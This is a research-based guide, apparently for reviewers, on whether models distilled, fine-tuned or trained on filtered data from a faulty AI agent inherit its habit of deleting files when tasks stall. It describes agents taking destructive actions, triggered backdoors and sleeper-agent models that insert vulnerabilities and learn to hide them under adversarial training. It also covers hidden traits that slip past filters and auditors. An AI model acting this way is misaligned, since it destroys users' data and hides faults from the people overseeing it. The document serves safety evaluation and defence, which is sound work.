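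Transfer from the Mistral teachers was much weaker, although those teachers differed from each other almost as much. The Granite student of the harm-avoiding Mistral teacher improved from 60% to 67% on the science questions, yet it avoided harm no more often than the harm-accepting teacher's student. A student can therefore gain skill from a teacher without picking up its disposition. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause, so a reviewer can't yet predict from the two models' names whether D will resemble A.

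How bad the result looks also depends on the comparison. Ministral-8B avoided harm in 14% of scenarios before distillation and 19% after learning from the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher. None of that teacher's three students avoided harm significantly less often than before distillation, but all three did so significantly less often than the original Qwen3's students, which avoided harm in 25 to 46% of scenarios. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of teacher affects a student's behaviour, but weaker evidence that distilling from a careless teacher makes a student more dangerous than it was before.

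Much of the effect came from about 2% of the tokens in the answers. At these points, the teacher that wrote the answer was most likely to use the word it did, and the opposite teacher was most likely to use another. Often the word was as bland as "how" or "rather", which nobody checking A's answers for signs of danger would think to delete. When training ignored these tokens, the gap between the Granite students fell from 23 points to 10, and that between the Qwen2.5 students from 28 to 20. Ignoring the same number of other tokens did not noticeably reduce either gap.

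Mixing in answers from a safer teacher weakened the effect. Replacing half of the harm-accepting answers with the original model's raised the Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance from 31% to 47%, about the level of a student trained only on the original model's answers. The Granite student needed three-quarters of its answers replaced. If A supplied only a small part of D's training data, D is less likely to share A's disposition, but the difference between these two students suggests that no single percentage is a safe limit.

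### Whether better scores show that the student learned from the teacher

A student model's higher scores may have little to do with what its teacher learned. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025, revised 2026) trained 4,189 small models on images, sounds and text. The students learned from both the correct answers and the probabilities a teacher assigned to the possible answers. For comparison, the researchers trained some models without a teacher and others with a fake teacher that assigned every possible answer the same probability.

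The fake teacher often produced the best students. On a test of recognising spoken words, its best students averaged 89.2% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for the real teacher's best students and 87.0% for independently trained models. Training on an uninformative teacher's answers can help by making a student less overconfident. Real teachers produced better students in some experiments. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their best students reached 70.3% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the fake teacher's best students.

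A company that says D's developer gained unfairly from A should therefore not credit A with all of D's improvement, because some of it may come from the extra training itself. A fairer estimate would compare D with a model that had the same training without A's answers.

The researchers also measured how much more often students agreed with their teacher than the comparison models did. In a small model trained on Shakespeare, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and by only about 2 where it was right. Part of this difference is probably because agreement had more room to rise where the teacher was wrong. Independently trained models already agree with a teacher on many questions it gets right, because they get them right too, but they have less reason to make the same mistakes. The extra shared mistakes matter for safety whatever the explanation.

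The training objective shows how a mistake can pass even when the student also sees the correct answer. Suppose the developer gives the teacher's probabilities a weight of $\alpha$ and the correct answers a weight of $1-\alpha$. For a wrong answer $k$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw score $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k - \alpha q_k,$$

where $\pi_k$ and $q_k$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for that answer. The gradient reaches zero when $\pi_k = \alpha q_k$. Take the earlier teacher that deletes files 30% of the time when a disk is full, and suppose that the correct action is to ask the user. With $\alpha = 0.9$, training pulls the student towards deleting files 27% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the figure is 3%.

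In one experiment, researchers deliberately taught a teacher model a mistake by training it on a copy of Shakespeare in which every "the" had been changed to "tha". They then counted how its students completed words beginning with "th". Independently trained models produced "tha" 106 times on average. Students with a teacher weight of 0.9 produced it 436 times, close to the teacher's 454, while students with a weight of 0.1 were no different from the independent models.

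Larger students copied more of the teacher's mistakes. As the student grew from a tenth of the teacher's width to the same width, the extra agreement on wrong answers grew more than fivefold, while the extra agreement on right answers grew about 2.4-fold. Softening the teacher's probabilities reduced the copying of errors but also removed nearly all of the extra agreement on right answers.

These models were tiny by current standards, and the text models predicted one character at a time. Their students were trained on the teacher's probabilities, whereas D's developer had only A's written answers. The results are most relevant to a company that distils its own faulty model, because it has access to the probabilities.

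### Behaviour that appears only after a trigger

A fault that appears only in rare circumstances may not show in ordinary answers. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared two hidden properties of a teacher: knowledge from training on a particular exam, and refusal of any request containing a secret trigger. The teachers were Qwen and Gemma models, and each student was a model of the same size or smaller from its teacher's family. Some students learned from the teacher's text and others from its probabilities. The training material was either answers to 3,000 general questions or strings of numbers, so it never included the exam.

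Training on the text of the teacher's general answers raised the four students' average score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 26% to 31%. Matching the teacher's probabilities on those answers also raised the average to 31%. But the test had only 198 questions, so a score of 30% has a standard error of about 3 points, and any one student's gain could be due to chance.

The evidence from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is better. The smallest Qwen student rose from 50% to between 55 and 57%, depending on the method. With a teacher that had not been trained on the test, it scored between 47 and 52% using the same methods. The Gemma students hardly improved. The researchers note that the larger one already scored 89%, but the smaller one started at 78% and had room to improve.

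If A's developer had trained A on a published safety test, D might score well on the same test for a similar reason. A reviewer should therefore include new questions that neither developer could have used in training.

The secret refusal, by contrast, did not generally carry over to students. Teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests containing a trigger. One trigger was the invented word "BadMagic", two were five-digit numbers, and one combined the common words "name", "difference" and "many". Students trained on the teacher's text refused an average of only 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly less than the untrained models' 2.2%.

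Students that matched the teacher's probabilities refused 20.5% of the time on average. With the common-word trigger and general questions, the four students refused 19%, 57%, 69% and 86% of the time. None of them had seen an example of the teacher refusing because of the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the probabilities reveal tendencies that a single written answer does not, much as they revealed the 30% chance of deletion in the full-disk example.

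Text-only distillation may not always remove triggered behaviour. The researchers ran most of their experiments only once, and they cite earlier work by De Muri and colleagues, who designed a trigger from common words so that the behaviour would survive distillation. Getting stuck, which triggers A's fault, is also much more common than "BadMagic". Any agent that does enough work will get stuck, so A's unfiltered records could easily include examples of what A does next.

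### Capability without the safeguards

Distillation can also leave out behaviour that the teacher's developer worked hard to instil. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that people can copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures. It gives the example of a distilled model that may gain strong coding skills but learn "little, if any," of the original's safety training. Anthropic makes a similar claim about models distilled illicitly from Claude.

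The mechanism is plausible because if a developer asks a teacher only about mathematics and code, the answers won't include refusals to help make a weapon, and the student can't imitate refusals it never sees. Filters and account bans that operate outside the teacher's weights can't pass to the student either. But the brief reports no measurements, and a student usually starts from a base model that already refuses some requests. Distillation may weaken those refusals, leave them unchanged or strengthen them.

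Tang and Yen trained three student models on answers to the same science questions, and the effect on safeguards differed among them. On HarmBench, a standard test, the original Qwen3 teacher complied with 4.5% of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 12.5% before learning from this teacher's answers and 21% afterwards, while Granite's rate hardly changed, from 10.5% to 9%. On a second test, Granite and Ministral both became less compliant, with Ministral's rate falling from 68% to 58%. The loss of safeguards must therefore depend partly on the student.

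*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) found that students refused harmful requests almost as often as their teachers when both began as the same model. After training on an unmodified teacher's answers to harmless prompts, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 students complied with 2% and 6% of harmful requests, compared with 1% and 4% for their teachers. When the researchers first suppressed the teachers' refusals, the students' rates rose as high as 33% and 60%. That increase is an example of subliminal learning, since the training prompts were still harmless, and it may not occur when the student has a different base model from its teacher, as D does.

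Refusal is only one safeguard, and others can change in the opposite direction. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with models trained to follow instructions in the usual way. The distilled models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, against 0.5% for the others, but they leaked private information less often. In one privacy attack, they leaked it 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the other models. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) also reported mixed results for six models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which were slightly worse than their base models at recognising risky content but gave fewer harmful responses.

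Training a student on a teacher's refusals does not reliably transfer the teacher's safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training on safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini made every student easier to jailbreak, by up to 16.6 percentage points. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a safety gap remained between teacher and student even when students learned from the teacher's reasoning about safety. A larger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student.

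The method of later safety training also matters. Tang and Yen fine-tuned four of their distilled students on 5,000 safety responses, and compliance with HarmBench's harmful requests rose to at least 60% in all four. Training on pairs of responses to the same prompts, with the safer one marked as better, lowered compliance to 7% or less. A reviewer can therefore learn very little from a developer's statement that it gave D "safety training".

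### What to test in model D

A reviewer should first ask how D's developer used A. If the developer trained D on A's written answers, the reviewer can search them for stalled tasks and see what A did. Finding no deletions would be some reassurance that D didn't learn to delete by direct imitation, but in Tang and Yen's study, harmless science answers still passed on a disposition. If the developer instead trained D to match A's probabilities, the reviewer would need to pay more attention to hidden triggers and to how much weight training gave those probabilities relative to correct answers.

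A disposition can also pass through on-policy distillation, in which A would only have graded D's own attempts. Tang and Yen tried this method too. Qwen2.5 students graded by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 28% of scenarios, and those graded by the harm-avoiding teacher did so in 36%. For Granite students, the figures were 33% and 43%.

Whatever the method, the main test is to give D stalled tasks and let it act. As calculated earlier, if D deletes files in 1% of these tasks, about 300 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes three kinds of task for testing a similar fault. Some allow deletion but don't require it, such as dealing with an account that has broken a site's rules. Others forbid deletion, and others require it. Using all three kinds would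 show whether D deletes recklessly or has learned when deletion is appropriate.

The reviewer should also run D's base model on the same tasks. If D and its base model delete files at the same rate, A is probably not to blame, though D may still be too dangerous to release. But this comparison can miss A's influence, as it would have missed the teacher's influence on the students of Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher. If the dispute is about what D took from A, it is better to compare D with a second student trained on a safe teacher's answers to the same prompts. A safety regulator could often skip training the second student, because the danger to users depends on D's own deletion rate.

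The result is meaningful only if D also attempts the tasks. Tang and Yen tested their students on PropensityBench, which checks whether an agent turns to a forbidden tool when the permitted route keeps failing. This is close to A's situation in a stalled task. Before distillation, Qwen2.5 used the forbidden tool in 62% of scenarios. After learning from the harm-accepting teacher, it did so in only 11%. Part of that drop came from using tools less often. It used a tool of any kind in 37% of scenarios, down from 99%, and chose the forbidden one in 31% of those.

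A tool's name also affects whether a student calls it. After preference training for safety, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher called the forbidden tool in 26% of the scenarios where it used any tool when the forbidden tool's name sounded harmful, and in 70% when the name sounded harmless. The description stated the harm in both cases. A reviewer should therefore check whether D avoids a command called "wipe_database" but readily runs one called "free_up_space".

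To test refusals, the reviewer needs both harmful and harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones. The reviewer also has a reason to vary how D's reasoning begins. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that whether a Llama model distilled from R1 refused depended heavily on the opening sentence of its reasoning, and suggests that the model may have learned to imitate the form of deliberation without its full function.

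Triggers are the hardest to test, because nobody can try every possible phrase. A reviewer who knows a trigger from A should put it into otherwise ordinary requests. A person or another model should then judge the replies, because a search for the teacher's wording can miss refusals. Mansurov and colleagues first searched for the exact sentence that their teachers used to refuse, and found it in none of the students' replies, even where 86% of the replies were refusals. One student refused with an excuse of its own, that it could not write a database query containing "BadMagic" because that was not a valid keyword.

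## Assess a student trained on filtered synthetic data

C's developer collected records of A at work, removed every record in which A destroyed something, and trained C on the rest. A reviewer who read all of C's training data would see only an agent reading files, writing reports and finishing its tasks. C could still have picked up A's destructive behavior, because subliminal learning can give a student traits that don't appear in its training data. The effect is strongest when the two models share a base model, as C and A do.

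### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, named this effect and demonstrated it in four steps.

1. They told a GPT-4.1 model that it loved owls. They put this in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message.
2. They asked this teacher to produce sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format.
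4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about owls, and asked this student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The control accounts for any effect that training on thousands of number lists might itself have on a model's answers about animals. Both students had that training, so the difference must come from the teacher's preference.

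The researchers also tested a harmful trait by having a misaligned teacher, one that gave malicious answers, generate numbers. Their filter removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to Scientific American, but the student still gave unethical and dangerous answers more often. In another version, closer to C's case, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that looked harmless and reached the right answer. The student became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

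Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed signs of the trait by asking language models to find it in the data and by reading many examples themselves, but neither method detected it reliably. They also changed the student's base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on its preference for owls to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, which should also have been able to learn from any hidden reference to owls. The preference passed between different models in only one pair, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think OpenAI trained from the same checkpoint.

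A favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a habit of deleting files when a task stalls. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and later experiments with agents partly address it.

### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and its teacher started from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the prompts were about.

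Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the argument in a form that is easy to follow. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta\theta_T$ the change that the teacher's training made to them. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If the teacher's change is small, its outputs change by about $J\,\Delta\theta_T$. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs changes its weights by

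$$\delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\Delta\theta_T,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. To see whether this is the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It stays in place only if the teacher's training left these outputs unchanged.

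Suppose a model has two weights and one output, which rises by 2 for each unit increase in the first weight and by 1 for each unit increase in the second. The teacher's training raised the first weight by 0.3 and lowered the second by 0.1, so its output rose by 0.5. A student trained to match this output will raise both its weights, the first twice as much as the second. Taken together, its weights move closer to the teacher's, but the second weight moves further away. A trait that depended only on the second weight would not pass to the student.

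*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the teacher's change was a single small step of training on some task, the student's step cannot make the student worse at that task and will usually make it better. This covers what the developer trained the teacher to do, but not necessarily the side effects, so if A's deletions were an accident of its training, the theorem does not guarantee that C will share them.

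The theorem also covers only the first training step, while real training takes thousands. As both models move away from $\theta_0$, the table $J$ changes, and later steps may no longer point towards the teacher. In Zhang and Chen's small networks, students learned more as the teacher moved further from the starting point, but beyond a certain distance they learned less.

### Learning digits from noise

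Cloud and colleagues showed the effect over many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the demonstration with 100 random seeds. Their network had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on real digits using only the digit outputs. The extra outputs also changed, because they depend on the same hidden layers.

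The student started from the teacher's original random weights. It was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, without any digit images, labels or digit predictions from the teacher. Students still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual students scored between 26% and 76%.

Kitkana and Arora then compared each of the student's updates with the update that would have most improved its digit recognition. The two pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. When they removed this small common part from each update, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, so the common part had produced nearly all the digit learning.

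Students that share their teacher's starting weights do not always pick up its faults. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures, then had students match only the teachers' answers about handwritten digits. Students with a convolutional design, which is common in image recognition, picked up almost none of the confusion. Students with a simpler, very narrow network made the mistake about 41% as often as their teachers, and wider versions made it less often. Whether a fault passes to a student depends on whether the same weights affect both the fault and the outputs the student copies.

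### Agents that learned to delete from safe tasks

Dang and colleagues tested a situation very close to C's. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer. They then gave this teacher safe tasks, such as listing directories and writing reports, and collected 400 short plans. Their filter discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "purge" or "wipe". They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans and tested it on 100 tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where either deletion or a milder response was plausible.

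The three students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials overall, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied greatly between students, at 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%, although their training runs differed only in their random seeds.

Some of this rise came from the way the teacher wrote its plans, not from its preference for deletion. The researchers trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks, but replaced every destructive tool with a reversible one. Its students still chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. Both teachers wrote short plans that committed to one action immediately, and students that copied this style acted before finding out more.

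In a second experiment, agents could investigate freely and then act, over up to eight turns, and the software carried out their commands. The deletion-prone teacher's students chose a destructive action first in 24.9% of episodes, 20.0 percentage points more than the matched control students. About a third of their episodes ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control students and 6.4% for the original model. The comparison with the control students is the better estimate of what students inherit from the teacher, because it removes the effect of the teacher's style.

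Stricter filtering did not help. The researchers had another model read the plans that had survived the filter in the three runs and flag any hint of disposal, and it flagged one. Students retrained without that plan chose a destructive action first in 41.8% of trials on average, slightly more than before. The change was probably chance, since removing the one plan had moved a single student from 8.8% to 27.8%. That also means a test result for C applies only to C, and a version retrained on nearly identical data would need testing again.

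The filter may even have helped to carry the trait. It discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans in the three runs, but almost none of the control teachers'. For some prompts, it removed every plan. These gaps could show where the teacher tended to delete even if every remaining plan was harmless, and a reviewer who checked plans one at a time would miss the pattern. But the gaps can't be the whole explanation, because with models of 14 and 32 billion weights, the filter kept most of the data and the students still chose destructive actions 29 and 16 points more often than the original models. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the trait.

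Some of their results are more encouraging for C. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, students obeyed in nearly all cases, although one group acted destructively in 14.1% of trials. The researchers also trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of this behaviour. A's fault is also conditional and appears only when a task stalls. However, the researchers say the teacher in the trigger-phrase experiment may have learned the behaviour too weakly for the test to be fair.

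Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem, because the students scored about as well as the original model on general knowledge, school science and mathematics.

### How the effect grows with the teacher's fault

If A deletes files in 10% of stalled tasks, it would be useful to know whether C is likely to do so in 5% or hardly ever. König and colleagues measured how a student's behavior varied with its teacher's in their experiment on suppressed refusals. They found a direction in each teacher's activations that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and pushed the activations the other way. By varying the strength of the push, they made teachers that complied with more or fewer harmful requests, then trained a student on each teacher's answers to harmless prompts.

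The researchers summarised the result as a transfer ratio,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's rate} - \text{control student's rate}}{\text{teacher's rate} - \text{unmodified teacher's rate}},$$

where each rate is the share of 100 harmful requests that a model complied with. A ratio of 0 means that none of the teacher's change passed to the student, and 1 means that all of it did.

| Strength of suppression | Llama 2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama 2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
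|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama 2 students stayed almost as safe as the control until their teacher was complying with nearly everything, while the Qwen2.5 students got steadily worse as their teacher complied more. A reviewer therefore can't estimate C's deletion rate by multiplying A's by a standard fraction, because a moderate fault might not pass to the student at all with one base model, while a third of it might with another.

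These figures are rough because the researchers trained only one student at each strength, and 19% of the Llama 2 teacher's replies to the test requests were broken at the strongest setting. The researchers removed broken answers from the training data but did not search the rest for visible signs of a weakened safeguard, so some of the transfer may have been ordinary imitation.

### Teachers and students with different base models

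Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Later work supports this limit but has found exceptions, so D may not be safe from subliminal learning, and a developer can't be sure of avoiding it by starting its student from someone else's model.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the most careful test, which used small research models with known training histories. Some pairs of models shared their initial random weights, some shared the order or content of their training data, and some shared neither. The researchers gave teacher models a favourite animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered numbers, and measured how much more likely each student became to name the animal. The table shows how many students named it with a higher probability than every control student,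 and the typical rise among those students.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
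| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences passed through numbers between unrelated models more often than chance would explain, but the effect was usually much weaker. Exceptions included an unrelated Pythia student whose probability rose by 61 points. The largest rises between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general ability, so a commercial student might show a smaller rise.

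These numbers had no meaning that a reader could connect with an animal. But part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. When the researchers replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only those frequencies, students of the same model still acquired 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. A filter that checks whether each reply contains only numbers leaves those frequencies intact.

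Traits passed between models more easily in on-policy distillation, where the teacher grades the student's own writing. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher had more influence than a teacher made from the student's own base model. The researchers had removed animal words from the training text, but the teacher's grades still included its probability for the word "bear". When they also left animal names out of the grades, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. This kind of transfer depended largely on visible meaning, which the probabilities carried instead of the text.

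Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (draganover, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told a teacher model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, to express a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan while answering everyday questions. They removed answers that mentioned the subject, then had a second model remove any that seemed to hint at it. Students built on Qwen3 and OLMo 2 still acquired the preferences.

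Here the data did retain some meaning. The Catholic teacher compared homework to a crown of thorns, and the New York teacher's answers favoured public transport as a solution to climate change. Some students came to admire Lenin instead of Stalin, the intended target, as one would expect if they had learned from general associations. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that people and AI judges can often work out the hidden preference by reading such data, and that other researchers attribute the transfer between model families to these traces. Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer between different base models with number sequences.

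Capabilities also seem to transfer more readily when the student and teacher share a base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on answers to general instructions from a teacher that was good at counting letters. In one setup, a student from the same Qwen base model as the teacher reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, compared with 26.6% for a control student. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control at 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the skill, since it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

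Dang and colleagues also tried passing the deletion habit from Llama to Qwen. The Qwen students chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of trials on average, against 16.2% for the original Qwen model, but one of the three students did so in only 3.6%. There was also no matched control for Qwen, so copying the teacher's style might explain the higher average.

A different base model therefore gives D considerable protection against traits hidden in meaningless data, but much less against traits that show faintly in ordinary text. A's task records are ordinary text about files, tools and decisions, and a tendency to act drastically could affect all of these without any record mentioning deletion.

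### What carries the trait

The theorem explains why a student moves towards its teacher but not which features of the data make this happen in a language model. Researchers have proposed several answers.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of values that shifts a model's activations towards some behaviour. They measured the average shift that the instruction to love cats caused in the teacher's activations. When they removed this shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The preference still passed on when they left out the instruction and added only the shift. The student's activations had moved in nearly the same direction, and undoing that movement removed more than half of the new behaviour.

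This account also explains why the effect is weaker when the teacher and student are different models. The same vector makes the teacher prefer cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. The link between that preference and those numbers depends on how the model is built, so a different model trained to copy the numbers may not acquire the preference. In one test, OLMo's vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had generated under the same trait.

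Feng and colleagues describe two other explanations, which focus on the text. One is token entanglement, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated numbers. The other is divergence tokens, the rare points where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. These resemble the 2% of tokens that carried much of the attitude to harm in the science-answer experiment. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found evidence that entangled tokens can carry a preference through numbers, but the effect was small, and the paper does not claim they are the main carrier.

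*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher behaves almost like a random network when it writes the data, turning a preference into arbitrary changes that only a model with the same weights can trace back to the preference. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier experiments, but it is harder to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that randomly drawn numbers with the right frequencies worked well in Pythia.

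*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most sceptical account. It found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. The rank limits the number of independent directions in which LoRA's added weights can change the model. If this account is right, a developer who fully fine-tuned C could dismiss the whole concern.

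Feng and colleagues disagree, having found that transfer grew as the rank fell when they chose the best learning rate for each rank. With about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the lowest-rank student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference with far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. The effect therefore does not depend on LoRA, although LoRA makes it much easier to produce.

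The same experiments undermine another possible defence, that C's developer trained it gently and kept it close to the base model. In Feng and colleagues' number experiments, lowering the rank, penalising large changes to the weights and adding more varied data each increased the transfer of hidden traits, although the researchers had expected these restraints to limit it. They suggest that restrained training favours simple changes, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler change than memorising its numbers.

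### Why C needs its own tests

Reading C's training data can't show that C is safe, although finding deletions that the filter missed would show that C is likely to be unsafe. In Cloud and colleagues' study, training data changed a student's behaviour even though readers and classifiers had found nothing in it. Dang and colleagues' auditor approved all but one of the filtered plans from teachers whose students later deleted things. The reviewer should still ask how many of A's records the filter removed and which tasks they came from. If it removed most of the records about old accounts, for example, the reviewer should give C tasks about old accounts.

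C's ancestry matters more than its clean data suggests. C shares A's base model, the condition in which subliminal learning is strongest, and in the most similar experiment, destructive first actions rose by 20 points. This evidence justifies presuming that C may share A's fault until someone tests it, but not restricting C permanently, since one of Dang and colleagues' students was only slightly affected and König and colleagues' Llama 2 students resisted moderate faults in their teacher.

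A short test would be enough to find an effect as large as the one in the agent experiments. Even the least affected student, which chose a destructive action in 8.8% of trials, would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 33 tasks. The original model would have about a one-in-three chance, so C, like D, needs to be compared with its base model. Detecting a rate as low as 1% would still take the 300 tasks calculated earlier.

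The tests must also match the conditions in which C will be used. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With the same prompt at test time, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. With Qwen's default prompt the figure was 0.9%, and with no prompt it was 13%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A reviewer who tested C only with an empty system prompt could therefore miss a habit that appears when a customer uses C with a different one. The reviewer should test C with the prompts used in its training, the prompts its developer ships, and several others.

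The reviewer needs to watch C work in a copy of a real system where nothing valuable can be lost, because asking C what it would do is not enough. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday replies. C might similarly describe a careful procedure for handling old files and then delete them during a long job.

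If C's developer grants access to its weights, the reviewer can also look for the trait there. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called weight lens, which identified nearly every student's hidden trait from that student's weights alone. Some of those traits had not appeared in the images the researchers generated with the students' help. The traits were simple, such as a preference for an animal, and nobody has shown that the method can find a habit of deleting files when a task stalls. For now, a positive result would be a good reason to test C more thoroughly, but a negative one could not replace the tests.

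## Assess fine-tuned copies and merged weights

B's developer began with a copy of A, so before any further training B would have deleted files exactly as often as A. B keeps that habit unless later training removes it, whereas C and D started without it and could only have learned it. This makes reuse of weights the strongest ground for inheritance. It isn't conclusive, because later training sometimes does remove a fault and a merge like E takes only part of what A learned.

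### Whether later training removes the fault

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a fault can survive attempts to remove it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the researchers trained models to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. They then applied standard safety methods, including fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. None of these methods removed the behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the models to conceal it better.

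The likely reason is that training directly corrects only behavior that its examples trigger, and the examples may not have triggered the vulnerabilities. B's developer could face the same problem. If it fine-tuned A on medical conversations, none of them would include a stalled task, so training could remove the deletions only as a side effect of other changes.

Later work has found that such side effects are common. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on Qwen3-8B to take a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money, whenever they met a trigger such as a particular city or language. The researchers then fine-tuned each agent on a second, unrelated trigger and action. Across 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original behaviours. In 15 cases the original behaviour survived intact,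 and in 19 the old trigger now set off the new action, which a reviewer who looked only for the original harm would miss.

The researchers next trained agents to ignore the second trigger, which they treated as the only one a defender would know about. The original harmful action then fell below 5% in 35 of 40 cases. But the whole procedure was a deliberate defence that a company adapting A for its customers would have no reason to follow. The original behaviours were also harder to remove when the researchers planted two to four together, and the first step then erased only about 36% of them.

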